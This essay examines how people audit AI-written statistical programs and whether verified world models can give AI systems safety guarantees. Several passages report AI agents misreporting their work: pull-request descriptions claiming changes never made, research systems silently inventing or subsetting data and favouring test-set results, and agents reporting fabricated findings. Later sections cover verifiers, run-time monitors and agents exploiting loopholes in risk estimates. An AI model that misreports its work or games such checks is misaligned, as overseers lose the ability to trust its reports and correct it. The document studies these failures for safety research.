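**Does the code match the description?** *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of mismatches between scientific papers and their code, distinguishes three kinds of mismatch, and this program has all of them. The description includes a step for a dead phone line that is missing from the code. The code includes a term labelled "regularisation" that the description omits. The two also differ on the prior for the rate, which is described as weak but allows only about three to five calls an hour.

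Judging whether the assumptions are plausible takes knowledge of the help desk. The negative binomial treats each hour's rate as a separate random draw, so it cannot represent a fault that lasts all afternoon. The last line acts as a second prior for φ, centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With φ that low, the model predicts far too many very busy hours, which the staff would notice.

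**Did the system gather the evidence fairly?** A rate of about four calls an hour is plausible, but the prior's centre and width almost exactly match the mean (4) and standard error (0.49) of the fifty counts. If the prior's numbers came from the data, the program uses the data twice. Leaving aside the last line, this would shrink the uncertainty about the rate from 0.49 to 0.35, as if the help desk had recorded a hundred hours instead of fifty. The code alone doesn't show where the numbers came from, because a manager might have suggested the same ones. It also doesn't show how many programs the system rejected, or that the system chose 0.6 to pass a check on the number of hours without calls.

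### How a kernel becomes a sentence

The case for auditability is that people can read the assumptions in a probabilistic program, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network. All the faults above are in the program's text or can be found by comparing it with the data and the revision history.

The Automatic Statistician translated its models into English. Lloyd and colleagues could automate this because their kernels combine in regular ways. A sum of kernels describes a sum of independent curves, so each term can be described in its own sentence. Within a product, each kernel changes the curve in a consistent way, so one kernel can be written as a noun and the others as its modifiers.

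| Kernel | As the noun | As a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| PER | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |
| SE | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
| LIN | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |
| WN (white noise) | uncorrelated noise | – |
| Changepoint | – | which applies until (or from) a given time |

The software produces a description in four steps:

1. It multiplies out the brackets, so that the kernel becomes a sum of products.
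2. It simplifies each product. For example, SE × WN becomes WN, because white noise has no correlation between different times for SE to weaken.
3. It picks the noun. PER takes priority, followed by WN, SE or a constant, and then LIN.
4. It adds the modifiers and fills in details from the fit, such as the length of a cycle or whether an amplitude is increasing.

One term in the model of the airline passenger data was SE × PER × LIN. PER translates to "periodic function", SE changes this to "approximately periodic function", and LIN adds "with linearly increasing amplitude". The description also includes the fitted period of 1.0 years.

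The reports also show how much each component matters. They list components in the order that most reduces the error on held-out data. Adding the cycle in the airline data cut that error from 34.03 to 12.44. The fourth component brought almost no improvement, and according to the report, such components may be artefacts of the search.

Because ABCD uses fixed rules to generate sentences from the kernel, its report cannot mention a component that the model lacks. But the report can accurately describe a bad model, as it did for unemployment, where ABCD's model later failed Lloyd and Ghahramani's test. The rules also work only for models written in a restricted language. When a language model writes a model in PyMC or Stan, it usually writes the description too, and the description is not guaranteed to match the code.

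### Descriptions that do not match

Most of the evidence on mismatches between an AI agent's work and its description of that work comes from ordinary software. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 code changes that five AI agents had submitted to public projects. They classed 1.7% as having badly mismatched descriptions, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22% it left out significant changes that the agent had made.

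The 1.7% is a rough guide at best. The automatic score compares, for example, the length of a description with the amount of code, and the file types mentioned with those changed. It found only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample, and it could not detect that a prior described as "weakly informative" is narrow.

Other comparisons are more reassuring. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions were about as close in meaning to the code as people's were. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that agents described individual edits better than people did but summarised whole changes less well. An auditor who reads only an agent's summary of a long program would therefore be relying on the kind of description that agents write less well than people.

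### Do transparent models help people catch mistakes?

An accurate description is useful only if it helps readers find faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. In the main experiments, the regression used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

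In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who were shown the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

To test whether people could catch the model's mistakes, the experiment used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this overestimate less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

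The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the coefficients made no significant difference among them, but among participants who got no warning, those who saw the coefficients again did worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment.

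I think these results apply more to people who use a model case by case than to auditors. The participants were not experts, and they were asked to estimate prices, not to look for faults in the regression. The researchers came closer to an audit when they read the coefficients, saw that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and designed an apartment that exposed the problem. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

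### People checking AI-written analyses

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to look for faults in eight data analyses that a language model had written as code. The participants read explanations of the analyses, which Virk and Liu had corrected by hand to match the code. Virk and Liu also warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who did best.

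Participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Many of these flaws could be spotted without technical knowledge. For example, when asked how to maximise sales, the AI considered only levels of spending that the company had already tried, and nobody objected. Participants noticed explicit errors more often than omissions. Although they worked in marketing, most did not notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored the season.

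In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu split the explanations into separate steps. This helped people catch one flaw, an analysis that tested a single price when the task specified a range. Eight of nine people caught it, compared with five of ten before. When the explanation also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that more information does not always make an audit better.

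Experts can also miss the most important problem if they see only the final analysis. Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training approved most of the analyses collected by Miao and colleagues, but they saw only about as much detail as a published paper provides. They approved analyses from both sides of each question because the bias lay in which analyses the agents tried and reported. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

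Code written by people is not a high standard for comparison. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a large project that reproduced papers in economics and political science and found coding errors in 25% of them, not counting minor problems such as missing packages.

### Thirty lines and three thousand

A reader can trace where the data enter a thirty-line program, list every prior and write the whole model as equations. But a fault in a program of several thousand lines may be far from the code that defines the model. For example, code that prepares the data might copy the outcome into an input column, and the model that later uses this column would look ordinary.

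Review time alone makes long programs much harder to audit than short ones. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites advice not to review code faster than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, thirty lines take nine minutes and 3,000 lines take 15 hours. Reading all 24 candidates from a BoxLM run, at thirty lines each, would take more than three and a half hours. Statistical code probably takes longer, because one number in a prior can change the conclusion. Google's guidance, quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), is that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for one change and 1,000 is usually too large.

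Reviewers also give each file less attention when a change contains more files. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 changes to 182 software projects. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. They also cite an experiment with 106 participants, who were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

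However, files were least likely to need a later bug fix when they were part of a change of around ten files, rather than a smaller one, perhaps because reviewers of very small changes lack context. Files with more review comments were no less likely to need a fix. Reviewers may comment most on difficult code, but visible reviewing activity is still poor evidence of a successful audit.

### What could make larger programs auditable

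Modular structure lets an auditor examine one part of a model at a time. This works well for the Automatic Statistician's sums of kernels, but parts of an ordinary probabilistic program can share parameters, so checking each part separately may miss a problem in how they combine. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) presents SlicStan, a version of Stan designed to make programs easier to build from parts, but mainly to fit models more efficiently rather than to help people review them.

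*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence for dividing up the work. It compares two AI systems for social science, with 100 runs each. In the first, a language model did everything. In the second, fixed code prepared the data and estimated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for identifying causes, and publication. Critical failures fell from 72% of runs in the first system to 16% in the second. But 35% of the second system's runs lacked a credible way to identify causes, so the 16% evidently doesn't count every weak analysis. A person could also stop a bad run before publication, which is useful but doesn't improve the analysis.

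Revision logs are the main way to check whether a system gathered its evidence fairly. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that do machine-learning research and write papers about it. Both sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or invented their own, without mentioning it in the paper. Both also favoured experiments that did well on the test set. A language model that looked for such flaws was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

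Bertran and colleagues also gave their AI auditor the full record of each analysis. In pilot runs, some agents had confidently reported results they had made up, and others had recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. Someone reading only a polished report could miss either problem, but the auditor could compare the reported numbers with the code's output.

**Static checkers** examine code without running it. A checker like SafeStan would reject the "regularisation" term in the help desk program, but it would accept the narrow prior and the missing phone-line failures. Other tools turn a program into something easier to judge. *Transforming Probabilistic Programs for Model Checking* (2020) describes one that works out how the variables in a Stan program depend on each other and then writes code to simulate data from its priors. A help desk manager who cannot read Stan could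 look at fifty simulated hours and object that the desk never gets thirty calls in an hour. Some of Virk and Liu's participants asked for this kind of concrete output instead of abstract error measures. The auditor has to choose the simulation carefully, though, because PyMC's standard simulation from the prior prints a warning about `pm.Potential` terms but ignores them, so it would not reveal the second prior for φ.

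Checking descriptions automatically is harder. *METAMON* (2025) presents a tool that compares a program's documentation with its behaviour in generated tests. The tool found 48% of the mismatches, and 72% of the ones it reported were real.

**AI-assisted review** is the only option here that can read thousands of lines of code as fast as a language model writes them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained language models to criticise code, and these critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers, and several praised the AI reviewers for finding problems in the papers' code.

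Help from a language model does not always improve an audit. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, had 288 researchers try to reproduce published social science and find errors in its code. Teams that used ChatGPT had no measurable advantage and found fewer major errors. Newer language models might do better, but they would still need information that is not in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. For bugs that required knowledge of the subject, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In one case, all five reviews raised a side issue and declared the faulty code correct. An AI reviewer might likewise question the "regularisation" term but have no reason to suspect the phone line.

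If AI both writes and reviews a model, people may approve something that none of them understands. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, development of that piece would stop. Nobody has yet shown that this reduces errors. Because the auditors would examine only a sample, they could discover that a team generally doesn't understand its work but could easily miss an isolated fault. If one of 200 components is faulty, auditing 20 at random has a 10% chance of including it.

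## Can such models carry a safety guarantee?

In most uses of a statistical model, a person can overrule a forecast that looks wrong. Guaranteed-safe AI would instead let an AI system act whenever a verifier proves from a world model that the action is acceptable. The proof would rely on that model, including any faults that the checks and the auditors missed.

### What the framework asks of a world model

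*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework. In it, the world model should predict what would happen after any output the AI system might give, in enough detail to express the safety specification. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it does not have to describe the whole world. Where feasible, it should err on the side of caution. It should also represent its own uncertainty, and people should be able to audit it or monitor it while the system runs.

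They rank the ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
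| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly made with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. |

One route they suggest is to have language models write probabilistic programs. They place it at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. They expect it to scale because AI does most of the work, and expect the programs to be readable because language models learn from code that people wrote. They name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges.

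BoxLM's programs would not reach Level 3 as they stand, because no expert audits them in full. The Level 2 test would be informative, since a language model that rarely writes a subject's established models will probably miss unfamiliar ones too. But the test can't reveal a mechanism that no scientist has proposed.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple rule for carrying doubt about the world model into the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least

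(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose an AI system makes one decision an hour for a year, or 8,760 decisions. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is 99.1%. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is 0.02% for the year but 97.6% for a single day. This is one reason to verify a system for a short period and then verify it again, which Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest.

Neither the rule nor Box's loop supplies ε. A held-out score measures errors under conditions like those in the data, and the data may not include rare events. For example, fifty hours without an overload are compatible with a true overload rate of almost 6%.

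### Two models that fit equally well

The framework needs to know what happens when the AI system acts, and data that people collected without intervening can't always show this. Suppose hospital records contain the dose of a drug, X, and the patient's heart rate, Y, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In model A, the drug raises the heart rate:

X ~ Normal(0, 1), Y = 0.8X + noise with variance 0.36

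In model B, the drug has no effect on the heart rate, but doctors give larger doses to patients whose hearts beat faster:

Y ~ Normal(0, 1), X = 0.8Y + noise with variance 0.36

If the noise is normal, both models give the same joint distribution, in which each variable has a variance of 1 (0.64 + 0.36 for the variable that depends on the other) and the correlation is 0.8. Any set of records therefore has the same probability under A as under B, so posterior predictive checks, held-out log scores and marginal likelihoods are identical, however many patients the hospital adds.

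Now suppose an AI system proposes a dose of 2, and the safety specification allows the heart rate Y to exceed 3 at most 0.5% of the time. Under model A, Y is centred on 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and exceeds 3 about 1% of the time. Under model B, setting the dose does not affect Y, which exceeds 3 about 0.13% of the time. A verifier would reject the proposal using model A and approve it using model B, with a correct proof in each case.

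Looking up past patients who received a dose of 2 doesn't help, because under either model about 1% of them had a Y above 3. In model B, this is because their high heart rates led doctors to choose that dose.

Box's remedy, a new experiment, does work here. If A is true, giving five randomly chosen patients a dose of 2 would typically multiply the odds in A's favour by about 1,500, but it would expose them to the risk in question. A dose of 1 is safer, because Y would exceed 3 at most 0.13% of the time under either model. About 15 patients at that dose would provide similar evidence.

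Background knowledge might also settle the matter, since a pharmacologist may know how the drug acts on the heart. A language model may have learned the same thing in training. The guarantee would then depend on the language model reproducing that knowledge accurately, which the hospital's records could not confirm.

### Bounding harm over many models

When the data don't settle which of two models is right, a cautious verifier can use the one that predicts more harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea mathematically and compares it to consulting a committee whose members' theories all fit the data. If one member is right, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the true probability, even if nobody knows which member is right.

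In practice, some candidate theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues weight each one by its posterior probability. Their simpler result applies to independent observations from a fixed process. The verifier picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Once there is enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory predicts, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

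This result requires the true theory to be among the candidates and all the candidates to be different distributions. Models A and B break the second condition. Suppose A starts with a probability of 10% and B with 90%, and the records never change these probabilities. Multiplying each model's probability by its risk gives 0.1 × 0.98% = 0.098% for A and 0.9 × 0.13% = 0.12% for B, so the verifier picks B and reports a risk of 0.13% forever, even if A is true.

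A stronger result drops both independence and the need for distinct candidates. The verifier works as follows:

1. Sort the theories from the most to the least probable, given the data so far.
2. Go down the list, keeping each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own.
3. Report the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure is never below the true probability of harm for any action. With δ = 5% and a prior of 10% for A, α has to be below 0.005. Model A easily stays on the list, and the verifier uses A's figure of 1%.

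The proof starts from how well a rival theory can do when the data come from the true one. The average ratio of their likelihoods is

Σ p_true(y) × [p_rival(y) / p_true(y)] = Σ p_rival(y) ≤ 1

On average, rival theories therefore don't gain probability relative to the true theory, so the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability does not rise in expectation. The probability that a positive quantity with this property ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability stays above δ times its prior, and step 2 keeps it on the list. The inequality fails for a program whose probabilities add up to more than one. Likelihood hacking could therefore push the true theory off the list, but the safe modelling language of Karwowski and colleagues would prevent this.

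Nothing comparable ensures that the truth is on the list. For the help desk with the faulty phone line, where about 3% of hours are overloaded, the Poisson model alone gives a bound of 0.3%. Adding the negative binomial model can raise the bound to 5.4%, which covers the true figure even though neither model is right. So a list of wrong models can give a valid bound, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result still holds for the closest candidates when the truth is missing. However, the closest candidate overall can understate the harm.

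The size of the prior also matters. If a language model writes a program of 300 tokens and gives each token a probability of 0.9, the whole program has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Many programs can express the same theory, which raises the theory's prior, but α might still have to be tiny. The list would then be very long, and for almost any action, some theory on it would probably predict harm.

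Bengio and colleagues saw this over-caution in a small experiment. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and a reward that was too high caused an explosion, which ended the game. There were 1,024 candidate descriptions of the rewards, one of them true. With a small α, the verifier prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as averaging the predicted harm over the posterior. Limiting the risk of each action also did not make the whole game safe. When the limit was 10%, explosions were common even for a verifier that knew the true theory, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

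Keeping several theories protects against mistaking records of harm for harm itself. Suppose that harm means someone was hurt in one theory, and that the records show someone was hurt in another. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. A small α keeps both, so an AI system that avoids harm under every theory kept would avoid tampering with the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

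Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to limit over-caution, compute the posterior efficiently, and stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

### How much of the world must the model contain?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and he rejected the hope of strong guarantees about the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the software would not cause it to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

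The two-arrow example supports him on this point, because checking the proof again would not show which way the arrow points.

Dickson also argued that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, he wrote, someone would have to simulate an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The framework requires less than this. One reader replied that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower goals, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme based on the framework, replied that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Even so, one example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that keeps the risk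 from any genetic sequence below a conservative limit, which would require modelling a great deal of biology.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. She calls such a model a sound over-approximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. "At most 1%" is a claim of this kind, and it holds under both A and B.

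A critic in Box's sense can refute an over-approximation but can't establish one. A single reading of 51 degrees would disprove the claim about the temperature, but even a million lower readings wouldn't prove it. Assurance has to come from elsewhere, such as the laws of physics or a tested safety valve. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but she acknowledges that the error from this simplification has no certified limit.

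She would therefore add a run-time monitor, which compares the world model's predictions with events and hands control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. One reader of Ammann's post called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible", and thought that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The second objection is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor tests that model.

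A monitor's usefulness depends on how quickly harm follows an error. Suppose the hospital's verifier used model B when A was true. The first patient's heart rate would probably be about 1.6, which is not unusual under B. After five patients, the average would be 3.6 standard errors above B's prediction, and the monitor should raise the alarm. By then there would be a 5% chance that at least one patient's heart rate had exceeded 3. That risk may be tolerable for a fast heartbeat but would not be for a disaster that can happen only once.

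### Can AI labour close the gap?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI makes large world models more plausible. They reason that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good argument that accurate prediction is possible, but the predictions might come from a neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off between accuracy and readability, especially for models of human behaviour.

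A sceptic commenting on the online announcement of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* thought that building a readable world model as predictive as the AI system itself was probably "totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. The sceptic also thought caution would not help much, because a cautious verifier would have to block all code if its world model couldn't distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown weakness.

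A defender replied that the world model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand a given earthquake without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions without modelling its users. The sceptic answered that safety variables can depend on almost any other variable. Who is right seems to depend on the system. Engineers know which loads matter to a bridge because they have tested its materials. In the hospital, anything that influences both the dose and the heart rate matters, even if the specification doesn't mention it.

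People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring safety for every behaviour in the set. A reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone would do this for human psychology. A set that included everything a persuasive AI system could get someone to do would include many harmful acts, so the verifier could approve very little.

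Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would greatly help with modelling before superintelligence. Proving has advanced quickly, but the evidence on modelling from Box's loop is mixed. Language models can now write and revise many candidate programs, but a substantial share of their first drafts are misspecified, and the checks miss some faults. More AI labour can add candidates and test statistics, but it can't decide between A and B from the hospital's records, because the records don't contain the answer.

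Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model moves the safety problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that time listing the threats and examining them directly. An explicit model does help here, because anyone who writes down A or B has to choose a direction for the arrow, and an auditor can then question that choice. But this benefit comes from stating the assumptions and doesn't require a proof.

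### Engineered systems first

A middle view is that guarantees will come first for systems that people have designed. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, wrote in a comment on Dickson's post that engineers should design systems whose safety they can verify, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. Another commenter, who favours proofs for software, wrote that a programmer could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, because that would require a description of every system the program might affect.

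The world model can be small when the claim is about the program itself. For an AI system that translates code from one programming language to another, for example, Dalrymple and colleagues would include only the permitted inputs and the abilities of a possible attacker. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Chess is an easier case than a disease or an economy, though, because people invented its rules and don't have to infer them from data.

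Physics might extend the range of such models. Omohundro argued that the known fundamental laws cover all ordinary experience and that engineers already have formal models based on them. Another commenter objected that these models rely on approximations specific to each use, and that engineers often set those approximations by measurement. To the extent this is true, even a Level 4 model would depend on comparing predictions with data.

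The main public test of the framework, Safeguarded AI, has moved towards engineered systems. This £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

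In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved so fast that he expected it to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that £18 million had gone to software tools for modelling and proof instead. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

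The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects there, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. The programme dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical processes, but the existing ones continue. One of these has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page describes a further £20 million call, which will pay three to six teams to build secure software. The teams must provide machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions about attackers, and a separate team will try to break each system, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*.

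Ammann cites as a precedent an American defence programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board. These results are good evidence that proofs can make software more secure, but much weaker evidence about world models that a language model infers from data, because the behaviour of software follows from code that engineers can inspect.

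Dalrymple and Ammann attribute ARIA's change of direction mainly to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so it does not show that larger world models are impossible. It does mean that the programme's largest planned test on physical systems will not take place. Ammann still lists scientific modelling, in fields such as epidemiology and climate, as a later goal, but she expects that the target there may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. Consistency can leave the risk uncertain, since Models A and B are both consistent with the hospital's records but their risk estimates differ by a factor of seven.
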